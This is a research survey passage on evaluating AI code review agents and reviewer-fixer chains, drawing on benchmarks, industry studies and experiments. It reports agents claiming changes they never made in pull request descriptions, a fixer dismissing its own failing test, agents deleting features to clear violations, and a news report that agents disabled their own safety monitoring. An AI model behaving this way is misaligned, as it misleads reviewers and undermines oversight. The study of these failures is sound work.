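The first two reasons mean that the tests missed real defects. The third is closer to a task-frame mismatch, because the maintainer has a constraint in mind that neither the agent nor the grader was given. The issue describes a fault in the software but usually does not say how the maintainers want code written, and the tests do not check that either.

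The reasons for failure changed as models improved. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than its predecessor's, but maintainers more often found that those changes did not work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests failed only because of poor code quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not treat the refusals as evidence of a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with standards. All five models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the share of refused changes may now be different. The refusals still show that an agent's change can pass a project's tests and be rejected by its maintainers.

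### Tests that require something nobody asked for

Test suites can also reject correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because many of the tests it had audited did this, and because models had seen some of the problems in training.

METR had found little of this. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR had not chosen these changes at random. The tests that OpenAI audited may not be typical of the benchmark either. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict.

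Benchmarks like SWE-bench wrongly reject some solutions because their tests come from the project's own fix. The tests use the names, messages and formats chosen by the developer who wrote that fix, but an agent sees only the issue. It can fail for not matching a choice that the issue doesn't mention.

Here is an invented case from the shop.

1. **The request.** The issue reads: "The product page hangs when the price service is down. Show a notice instead."
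2. **A valid solution.** The agent limits the wait to two seconds and adds a function called `price_text`, which returns "Price unavailable" if no answer arrives. The page loads and customers see the notice.
3. **The hidden expectation.** The shop's developer had fixed the same problem months earlier with a function called `price_label`, and wrote this test for it:

```
from shop.pages import price_label

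def test_notice_when_service_is_down():
    assert price_label("mug") == "Price unavailable"
```

4. **The wrong verdict.** The test stops at its first line, because the agent's code has no function called `price_label`. The grader records a failure without ever checking what the page shows.

The agent could have passed only by guessing the name. The test might be fine within the shop's codebase, where other code calls `price_label`, but then the issue should have mentioned the name.

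The Code Review Agent Benchmark contains a real example of a similar problem. A pull request to PostHog, a product analytics tool, added a field for a list of column names, each up to 200 characters long. The human reviewer asked for a TextField, a type without a length limit, because somebody might enter three 60-character names and run out of space. Claude Code also flagged the limit. It warned that long names might fail to save, and suggested either allowing 400 characters, as a similar field in the project did, or documenting the restriction.

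The test for this comment checks for the word "TextField" in the source code. The coding agent's revision followed Claude's advice and failed the test, so the benchmark counts the issue as missed. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues defend this result by arguing that a higher limit only reduces the problem, whereas a TextField removes it. They also compared the two reviews using a judging model, which classified them as raising the same concern, so the comment counted as a hit under that grader.

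Their objection to Claude's fix is reasonable, but the test is narrower because it reflects one reviewer's preferred solution. Storing the names as JSON, a general format for structured data, with no limit on their length would also remove the problem, but it would fail the test. The key also includes the reviewer's reason for the preferred solution, which is doubtful because the human comment seems to misdescribe the code. On the line shown in the paper, the limit applies to each name separately, so three names of 60 characters would fit.

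The benchmark's final check cannot catch a problem like this. It gives the human comment to a coding agent and keeps the test if the agent passes it. The PostHog comment names TextField, so the agent has the word it needs. A reviewer who found the same fault independently would have no reason to use that word.

That check did remove many other tests. When given the human comment, the agent passed the test for only 234 of the 481 comments with working tests. Some of the 247 failures may have been the agent's fault, and in others the test may have required something the human comment did not say. Of the remaining tests, 82% inspect the text of the code instead of running it, which makes them more likely to depend on one particular solution. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 for how faithfully the tests captured the comments and reported 84% agreement. They attributed the remaining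 cases to tests that covered only part of a comment or fitted one implementation too closely.

In the earlier table, Codex passed 38% of the tests that run code but only 16% of those that inspect its text. Codex may have found faults but recommended different fixes from the human reviewers. Or it may be weak on documentation and design, which are hard to test by running code. The pass rates are consistent with either explanation.

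### Why a score does not reveal the cause of a miss

A benchmark can show whether one reviewer finds more of the listed defects than another under the same conditions, and whether a new version of a reviewer has improved. Comparing scores across benchmarks is much less informative, because a reviewer that scores 30% on one and 60% on another may have performed equally well on both.

Benchmark scores also don't distinguish a wrong task frame from weak analysis, because both are recorded as the same miss. A reviewing model that misses the faulty query in LangChain's code may never have learned the project's rule, or it may have read the rule and not applied it.

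A model called Luna had done poorly in Hollon's main results because it tended to report a few findings and stop. On 20 of the tasks, Hollon gave it a new prompt with instructions to work out what the change did, trace which parts of the system depended on that, and check its findings against the callers and tests. Luna's F1 rose to 32%, higher than two other models scored on the same tasks with the original setup.

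Luna received no new tools or extra facts about the project, so missing information cannot explain all of its earlier misses. But the new setup also used high reasoning effort, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt may have helped Luna analyse the code, or it may have changed what Luna treated as part of a review, which belongs to its task frame.

None of these benchmarks reruns each task with the relevant rule added, such as "Every database query must check the customer", which would help show which misses came from not knowing the rule. Benchmarks with acceptance criteria fixed before any work starts come closer, because the agent, the reviewer and the grader can then all use the same list.

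## Records from deployed AI reviewers: which comments lead to changes

The changes that a deployed AI reviewer checks have no reference answers, so researchers usually count a comment as useful if somebody acted on it. In some studies, this means the author later changed the code as requested. In others, it means the author used the suggested lines, agreed in a reply or marked the comment as resolved.

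### What it means when someone acts on a comment

Such a count is at best a rough measure of precision. An author may follow a mistaken comment because that is quicker than arguing, or leave a correct one for later. The count cannot measure recall, because a reviewer leaves no comment on a defect it misses.

Suppose a reviewing model makes three comments on the strict shop's price page, asking the agent to rename a variable, add a line of documentation and retry the price service three times. The agent does only the first two. Two thirds of the comments have led to changes, but the page still shows old prices. For reasons like this, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recommend treating acceptance as a sign of how people respond to comments, not as a measure of precision.

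Developers seem more likely to act on AI comments that are easy to apply. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI reviewers that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks. Developers acted on 23.2% of AI comments when more than about half of the comment was code, compared with 4.2% when it contained no code. Code takes little effort to paste in, but a reviewer that offers it may also have found something more specific.

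Whether a comment leads to a change is an even weaker measure of its usefulness when an agent responds, since an agent told to resolve every comment will make them all look useful. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, but an AI reviewed an agent's code in only 928 of them. A related change directly followed the AI's comments in 30.9% of those 928, compared with 24.5% when a person had written the code. The rate may be higher because the comments were better or because the agents were more compliant.

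### What Meta's reviewer commented on

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compared the subjects of human and AI review comments at Meta. A language model sorted the comments into six themes.

| Theme | Human comments | All AI comments | AI comments that engineers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
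| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

The first two columns are not directly comparable. The 2,000 human comments were filtered to those that led to a code change, while the 2,000 AI comments were a random sample that included ignored ones. In the older Microsoft studies, which filtered less, only about 15% of human comments concerned defects. The gap between all human comments and all AI comments could therefore be much smaller than in the table.

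The last column covers the 712 AI comments that led to a change, so it is fairer to compare that column with the human one. Maddila and colleagues conclude that the problem is what the AI writes, not what engineers will accept from it. They add that engineers act on AI comments about correctness, security and code quality at rates comparable to those for human comments. The table cannot confirm this because it gives the mix of accepted comments, not the share of each kind that engineers accepted.

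The table suggests that engineers ignored most of what the AI wrote. Out of 1,000 AI comments, about 20 would concern security. If engineers accepted all 20, and security comments made up 20.1% of those accepted, then they accepted only about 100 in total. So if both AI samples came from the same pool, at most about 10% of the AI's comments met the standard for acceptance. That standard also required a positive reaction and at least one reply. An engineer may well fix a style problem without replying, so the accepted comments could look more serious than the full set of comments that led to changes.

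One explanation for the AI's mix of comments is a task-frame mismatch about the purpose of the review itself. The reviewing model may have checked code against general good practice, while the engineers wanted to prevent failures and security holes. Alternatively, the model may have commented on whatever it could judge from the diff. A missing line of documentation is visible in the diff, but whether a query exposes another customer's data may depend on a rule stored elsewhere.

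The figure for code design doesn't fit the second explanation well. Maddila and colleagues point out that design comments need broad knowledge of the system. Yet their share of the AI's comments was more than four times their share of the human comments. A model that commented only on what it could judge should have made fewer of them.

Meta also built a second reviewer, Spotlight, on the same underlying model and told it to prioritise correctness, security and performance. On the 208 changes with known issues, Spotlight found 9.7% of the issues and the older reviewer found 3.3%. Both missed over 90% of the issues, even though the test set contained only issues that a reviewer could find from the diff. The new priorities may not explain all of Spotlight's advantage, because it also had a second pass that discarded weak findings.

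Differences among other products support the first explanation. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 99% of comments by Cursor's reviewer reported defects, while for six other AI reviewers the most common type was a suggestion for improving code that worked. Differences this large probably reflect what each company designed its reviewer to do. Human reviewers also used comments to find out what a change was for, in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. More than 95% of AI comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement, so AI reviewers seldom asked the questions that might have exposed a misreading of the task.

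The code under review also affects the mix of comments. According to Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on Claude Code's pull requests suggested restructuring working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Maddila and colleagues do not report that people and the AI reviewed the same changes at Meta, so differences between the changes could account for part of the gap between human and AI reviewers.

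### Why the rates run from 1% to 74%

Many review comments include replacement code that the author can commit directly. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 such suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of 25,673 from human reviewers. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted only if the committed code was closer to the suggestion than to the original and stayed in the merged version.

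This standard misses some comments that helped. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. In 24.0% of cases the developer had made a different fix, so the comment had probably identified something worth fixing. In 28.7% the suggested code was wrong, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or the project already handled the problem.

Factors other than better judgement may explain part of the human lead. People included code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers, so people may have offered code only when they were surer of it. Authors may also adopt a human reviewer's suggestions because they need that person's approval to merge. Knowledge of the project probably helped too, since developers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, for example about renamed classes or local conventions.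 AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about how the code functioned because these were invalid, meaning wrong, redundant or out of scope. They rejected 31.6% of the comments about maintainability for clashing with the project's practices and 25.1% for being invalid. CodeRabbit may have lacked information about those practices, as with the convention in the Lightning-AI project.

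However, developers had replied to only 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 94%, depending on what developers did about the others.

The older studies tested models that are now obsolete. Sun and colleagues examined 4,486 comments from four AI review tools running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 1,166 human comments from the same projects. Language models judged that later code changes addressed 19.2% of the best tool's comments, 0.9% of the worst tool's and 60.0% of the human comments. These are shares of all comments, although the paper's discussion describes them as shares of valid comments. Among comments with a specific suggestion and a clear outcome, changes addressed 25.7% of the best tool's and about 79% of the human ones.

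The best tool, an early open-source reviewer from CodeRabbit, gave its model the pull request's title and description along with more than 400 words of instructions. The most widely used tool sent the diff with a short general prompt, and developers addressed 4.2% of its comments. Tools that supplied little context often produced the sentence "Without more context, it is difficult to provide further suggestions". The tools differed in too many ways to tell how much the added context helped.

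The highest rate comes from *Automated Code Review In Practice*, a study by Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) of a GPT-4-based reviewer at the appliance maker Beko. Developers marked 73.8% of the reviewer's comments as resolved, ranging from 55% to 90% across three projects. Company policy required them to label every comment before merging. The researchers counted 157 commits (saved sets of edits) after review comments, against roughly 1,040 comments marked as resolved. One commit can settle several comments, but the researchers acknowledge that developers may also have marked comments as resolved without changing anything.

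After Beko introduced the tool, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The average fell by half in one project and rose in the other two. The tool wrote 3.65 comments per pull request and human reviewers continued to write about 0.3, so authors had more comments to deal with. One developer complained that the tool suggested fixes to code outside the scope of the task.

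| Study | What counted as success | Out of | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | The author marked the comment as resolved | Labelled comments on merged pull requests | 73.8% | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer accepted the comment | Comments with a reply | 36.4% | Not measured |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes addressed the comment | All comments on merged pull requests | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60.0% |
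| Zhong and colleagues | The final code moved towards the suggested code | Comments with suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |

A single reviewer could get figures like these on all four measures. Imagine one that writes 100 comments with suggested code. Developers use 15 of the suggestions, fix another 10 faults differently and ignore the other 75 comments. Adoption is 15%, and the share of comments addressed is 25%. Developers reply to only 13 comments, agreeing with 5 and objecting to 8, so the acceptance rate is 38%. If they must label every comment before merging, and mark 45 of the ignored ones as resolved to get them out of the way, the share marked resolved is 70%.

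The tools and projects themselves also differ. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes how studies of agents' pull requests drew largely on one dataset but reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, projects and thresholds they included. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies. In both studies that measured people and AI the same way, developers acted on human comments at least three times as often as on AI comments.

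### What developers found missing

Two other companies reported developers' opinions but did not count how many comments led to changes. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that was given only the changed lines and the function around them. Nine developers used it for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. When asked what poor reviews lacked, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it made factual errors. A reviewer that isn't given the purpose of a change could easily focus on the wrong areas, but the tool's small and already old models could also explain these failures.

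In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), developers at WirelessCar, which makes software for connected cars, said that pull requests sometimes didn't explain the reason for a change. The researchers built an assistant that could search the diff, the project's code and the ticket containing the requirement, and ten developers tried it on two real pull requests. One particularly liked the link to the requirement because they began every review by opening the ticket "to see what is supposed to have been achieved here". Others attributed the assistant's remaining weaknesses to documents it could not access, such as descriptions of the system's architecture and internal conventions. Developers valued this task context, but the trial does not show that it improved the reviews, because nobody used the assistant without the ticket.

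### Descriptions that do not match the code

Many reviewing models never see the ticket and learn about the task mainly from the pull request's description, which the agent may have written.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 descriptions by five agents against the code. They scored each description on three signals:

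- whether its length suited the size of the change (weight 0.3)
- whether the kinds of file it mentioned had in fact changed (0.4)
- whether its wording fitted the type of task, such as a bug fix (0.3)

They classed a pull request as highly inconsistent if its total was below 0.61. For example, if a description claims new tests but the agent changed no test files, it might score 0 on the second signal and 1 on the others. Its total would then be 0.6, which counts as highly inconsistent. A description that fails only the first signal scores 0.7, which doesn't.

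By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the method had a precision of 74% and a recall of 55%. If those figures held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the labelled pull requests were not a simple random sample.

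The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. The most common type (45.4%) was a claim of changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or consisted of placeholder text.

Projects merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Some of the rejected ones may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If so, projects would have rejected them because the agent never did the work it announced.

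The highly inconsistent pull requests that projects merged took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, about 3.5 times as long as the 16.0 hours for the others. This comparison is fragile because only 115 highly inconsistent pull requests were merged. The paper's breakdown by agent leaves out three of them, all by OpenAI's Codex. The remaining 112 averaged about 34 hours, compared with 13 for the more consistent ones in the same breakdown. For the 55.8-hour average to be right, the three omitted pull requests must have averaged about five weeks. Copilot's and Devin's highly inconsistent pull requests merged faster than their more consistent ones, though the two agents had only 13 such merges between them.

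A reviewing model can in principle catch a claim about work that is missing from the code by checking the diff. But the diff can't reveal the error when a description matches the code and misstates the request. For example, the strict shop's agent might write, "Keeps the product page useful during outages by showing the last saved price." This describes the diff accurately and would score well on all three of Gong and colleagues' signals, but it would pass the agent's misreading on to a reviewer with no other source for the request. The 1.7% does not include cases like this, and counting them would require comparing each description with the original request.

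## Tests of agent chains: what happens after a mistaken or misread review

Counting the review comments that developers acted on does not show whether the code improved. In an automated pipeline, possibly no one checks this, because each comment goes to another agent as an instruction. That agent, the fixer, may be a new session of the acting agent or a different model. It has to work out its task from the comment, so a mismatch can arise at this step even if the reviewing model understood the original request.

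Suppose the strict shop's reviewing model correctly comments, "The saved price may be out of date." The shop asked for the page to show "price unavailable" instead of a saved price, but a fixer that sees only the diff and the comment wouldn't know that. It might reasonably respond by printing a date beside the saved price, saving prices more often, or deleting the price display.

A fixer may also act on a comment that a person would have rejected. Lin and colleagues sorted 17,500 rejected CodeRabbit comments by the reason for rejection. In 23.7% of cases, the developer had deliberately chosen the imperfect solution that CodeRabbit suggested improving, and in 10.0% the suggestion went beyond the purpose of the pull request. A fixer that doesn't know about the trade-off or the purpose can't reject a comment for those reasons.

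### Imbue's chain of three agents

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment with a chain of an implementer, a reviewer and a fixer. The implementer and fixer were Claude Code agents, and the reviewer was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or the open-source tool Vet. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and none saw another's conversation. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real projects. Imbue ran hidden tests on the code before and after the fixer's edits.

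The mean score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. Some of the fixers' work was useful but not covered by the tests, such as stopping a program from repeating its setup every time someone asked for its version. In one task, the implementer's code passed 22 of 23 tests, and every fixer that received the review raised this to 23, but in other tasks the fixer broke working code.

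One of the broken changes was to qutebrowser, a web browser that scaled percentages wrongly when reading a colour's hue. Claude Opus corrected the scaling, and its code passed all the tests. Vet then asked for new tests covering percentages and boundary values. The fixer, a weaker Claude Sonnet model, added them but also rewrote the rounding. When it ran the tests, one failed because of its new arithmetic, but it dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes".

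The reviewer had asked only for tests, so the fixer got the scope of its task wrong, which Imbue calls overreach. But Sonnet also made an arithmetic mistake and misjudged the failed test, so a more capable fixer with the same misunderstanding of the task might have done no harm.

To see how often this happens, Imbue had Vet review 15 changes that already passed every test. Vet reported issues in eight of them, recommending more tests in six and pointing to an error or a possible edge case in two. After fixers addressed the findings, one of the 15 tasks scored worse than before. One in 15 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%, so the experiment shows that a chain can damage correct code but not how often.

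Imbue also varied the length of the comments. The full version from Claude Code Review included its reasoning and was more than 6,000 characters long, while the summary had fewer than 1,000. The table shows how many lines the fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks.

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
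| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

Sonnet's averages depend heavily on a few large edits. If each row covers 16 trials, the largest edit accounts for about 21 lines of the 46-line average. Without the largest edit in each row, Sonnet's averages would be about 26 and 10, which is still a clear difference.

Changing more lines does not necessarily make code worse, but in one case it did. Opus had reorganised how Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, works with the Linux security system SELinux, and its code passed 16 of 17 tests. The reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given the summary, Sonnet fixed all three by changing 4 lines, and the code still passed 16 tests. Given the full comments, it changed 113 lines across 8 files, and the code then passed only 8 tests.

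According to Imbue, the longer analysis of the faults gave Sonnet, the weaker fixer, enough material to invent its own approach. The length may also have made the job seem bigger than it was. Either way, Sonnet did more than was needed to fix the faults.

The fixer's original instruction was to fix the issues in the review comments. Imbue tried softer versions, such as telling the fixer to address an issue only when confident that the fix was correct. All of them reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. The exact wording mattered little as long as the fixer could skip hard issues.

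With this permission, the fixer can be right to leave a comment unaddressed. Under the original instruction, that was a failure even if the code was fine. Some of the skipped issues will be real faults, so Imbue recommends that people check whatever the fixer skips.

### Clearing the comment without doing the job

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested three Claude models on 25 pull requests containing 31 planted violations of project rules, such as a new command without its required test. The models worked on each pull request five times alone, with instructions to review it and fix any problems, and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a checker made by Wynter's company. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair.

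Agents often removed a violation by deleting the new file that contained it, along with the feature the pull request was supposed to add. CodeAssure normally warns the agent when this happens, so Wynter also ran the experiment with that warning turned off. The table counts a repair only if the code compiled and kept its feature.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings and warning | Feature removed alone | Removed with findings, no warning | Removed with findings and warning |
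|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

The findings clearly helped, but on their own they did not stop agents from deleting features. A finding identifies what is wrong with the code but not what must stay true while the agent repairs it. The warning adds that constraint. A benchmark that checked only whether the violation was gone would have counted every deletion as a success.

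Agents could also satisfy the warning without keeping the feature. In 21 of the repairs that Wynter's first check had accepted, the agent kept the new Python file but removed the behaviour the file was meant to add. The warning covers only deleted files, so it did not detect these removals.

Haiku sometimes did too little. One pull request added a required input to a function, but four existing calls did not provide it, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs with this finding, but it fixed all four calls in every run without findings. Sonnet and Fable gave the input a default value, which fixed every call. Haiku apparently treated the findings as a complete list, so an incomplete review made its work worse than no review. Wynter suggests telling fixers to look for related problems beyond those reported. That might help Haiku here,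 but it could encourage the kind of overreach that Imbue saw in Sonnet.

CodeAssure detected all 31 planted violations, so these results show how fixers respond to unusually good comments. When Haiku and Sonnet received comments from GitHub Copilot instead, their repair rates were not significantly different than when they worked alone. Copilot's comments might have been better if Wynter had given it the projects' rules as custom instructions.

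Wynter also included five pull requests without a planted defect. Working alone, Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% and deleted the feature in the other 20%. With comments from Copilot, Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. When CodeAssure reported nothing, all three models did not change the code.

The agents working alone seem to have taken "fix any problems" to mean that problems existed, much like the reviewers that raised false alarms on correct code when asked for a fix. But the agents with CodeAssure were told to fix only the reported findings, so an empty list left them with nothing to do. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the instruction. Wynter also didn't run the projects' tests on the edited code, so the edits may have been harmless.

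### Stepping in before the agent acts

A reviewing model can also intervene while the agent is still working. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where agents paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. The agents could go wrong by following an outdated policy or missing a memo that changed the promised delivery dates.

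A second model, the supervisor, saw the agent's task, standing instructions, tools and everything it had done so far. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor let the agent proceed or replaced the action with another. It could replace only one action per run and could not send the agent a message. After a replacement, the agent continued on its own.

Canale and Soulis restored each run to the point of the intervention, then let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its original action. They measured the effect of the intervention as the difference between the two success rates. They did this for 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, without telling the supervisor which were which.

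| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Effect on their success rate | Stepped in on succeeding runs | Effect on their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
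| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

The supervisor's interventions rescued between about a third and nearly half of the failing runs and did no net harm to the succeeding ones. An effect of 0.8 points is one extra success in 125 continuations. In most of the unnecessary interventions, the supervisor issued a refund or email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still completed the task.

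The choice of runs probably made harm less likely. Canale and Soulis kept a successful run only if the agent succeeded in at least 80% of replays, and a failed run only if it succeeded in at most 20%. This excluded borderline runs, which a needless intervention might have broken more easily. All the agents were small models, and the shop had an exact definition of a correct result, which many real requests lack.

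The supervisors' instructions may also have helped. Canale and Soulis told them that both interrupting a good run and letting a mistake through would count against them. Many of the code reviewers in earlier experiments were told only to find faults. But nobody varied the supervisors' instructions or withheld the task from them, so the experiment does not show which of these conditions mattered.

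GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate on the same 62 runs by 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run afterwards and could choose where to correct it, compared with 30.6 points when it had to decide during the run. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of redoing the pending action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs. An agent can still repeat its mistake after reading the right document, so giving it the missing information did not always correct its understanding of the task.

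### When stepping in does more harm than good

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that interventions could do serious damage. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning that failure was likely.

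On questions that required combining several facts, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent running MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. Success rates for two other models fell by 0 to about 7 points. On simulated household tasks, where all three models usually failed, the interventions mostly raised success rates slightly, by at most 2.8 points (for Qwen-3-8B).

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. The success rate then changes by

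*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

and intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks, about 89% of runs failed, intervention rescued about 12% of these, and it broke about 56% of the successful ones. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 points. If only half the runs had failed, the same interventions would have cost 22 points.

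In ReplayRCA, *d* was close to zero, so intervening helped even though the supervisors sometimes intervened needlessly. One likely reason is that its supervisors chose a specific new action, whereas the critic only signalled that something was probably wrong and left the agent to guess what. Replacing the action also leaves the agent no comment to misread. But the two experiments used different agents and tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

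The formula also applies to a chain with a fixer. Imbue's one regression in 15 correct tasks gives a *d* of about 7%. If the chain rescued a fifth of the faulty changes, it would improve the overall success rate only where more than a quarter of the changes were faulty. With a *d* of 32%, the upper end of the range consistent with Imbue's result, the threshold would be about 62%. An operator would need to test the chain on far more than 15 correct tasks to know whether it is worth running on the operator's own changes. The calculation also gives rescues and breakages equal weight, which may be wrong for code that already works for customers.

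### Failures in larger groups of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on one task. In the final version, they sorted the failures from 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | A kind that can involve task-frame mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44.2% | Ignoring task requirements (11.8%) |
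| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%) |

The 44.2% of failures includes more than misread requests. Only about a quarter of them involved ignoring task requirements, and others were design problems, such as agents repeating steps they had already finished. "Misalignment" here means that the agents failed to communicate or coordinate. Written agreements between agents might prevent some of those failures. Incorrect verification includes cases where the reviewer checked for the wrong thing or did a poor job of checking for the right one.

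In one trial, adding a check of the result against the overall objective raised the success rate by 15.6%, which suggests that some of the original checks were too narrow. But the systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the shares may be quite different for current agents.

Separate categories can also hide how one failure leads to another. If a vague request leads a reviewer to make the wrong objection, and a fixer breaks the code by acting on that objection, then specification, communication and verification have all failed. A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often agents misunderstand each other and still get the right result.

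Agents can also misread what they are allowed to do. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents in two cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. However, OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

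## Trials of methods that settle the task before the work starts

A reviewer or fixer often cannot tell from the code what a change was for. Several groups have therefore tried to settle the task before the agent starts, so that whoever judges the work later uses the same task statement.

Such a statement can fail at three points, which *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls specification coverage, delivery fidelity and fulfilment. Coverage fails if nobody wrote down the strict shop's rule against outdated prices. Delivery fails if the rule is in the issue but the reviewing model gets a summary without it. Fulfilment fails if the agent reads the rule and shows a saved price anyway. Settling the task in advance is meant to prevent the first two failures. A review should catch the third, but only if the reviewer has the rule.

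PersonaCodeBench pairs 100 existing coding tasks with simulated users who have their own needs, such as a shop owner who cannot install software. The users reveal these needs during the session, but the researchers fix the requirements and the conditions for meeting them beforehand. Of the 874 runs in which the code passed the original tests, 179 (20.5%) failed the user's added requirements. The rate in ordinary work may well be lower, because the researchers looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve without the added requirements but not with them.

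In one group of tasks, the benchmark also uses a program to reject any message from the simulated user that does not contain the requirement character for character. This prevents careless paraphrasing, but the agent can still misunderstand the exact words.

### An agreement between builder and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), an engineering post by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes three agents that built whole applications from requests of one to four sentences. A planner expanded each request into a specification. A builder implemented it in stages, one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested each stage by clicking through the running application as a user would.

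The planner left out technical detail on purpose, because a mistake there would have carried through to everything built on it. The builder and evaluator made the broad specification testable by agreeing before each stage on what "done" meant. The builder proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator checked that this was the right thing to build, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. In a program for making video games, the level editor stage had 27 criteria.

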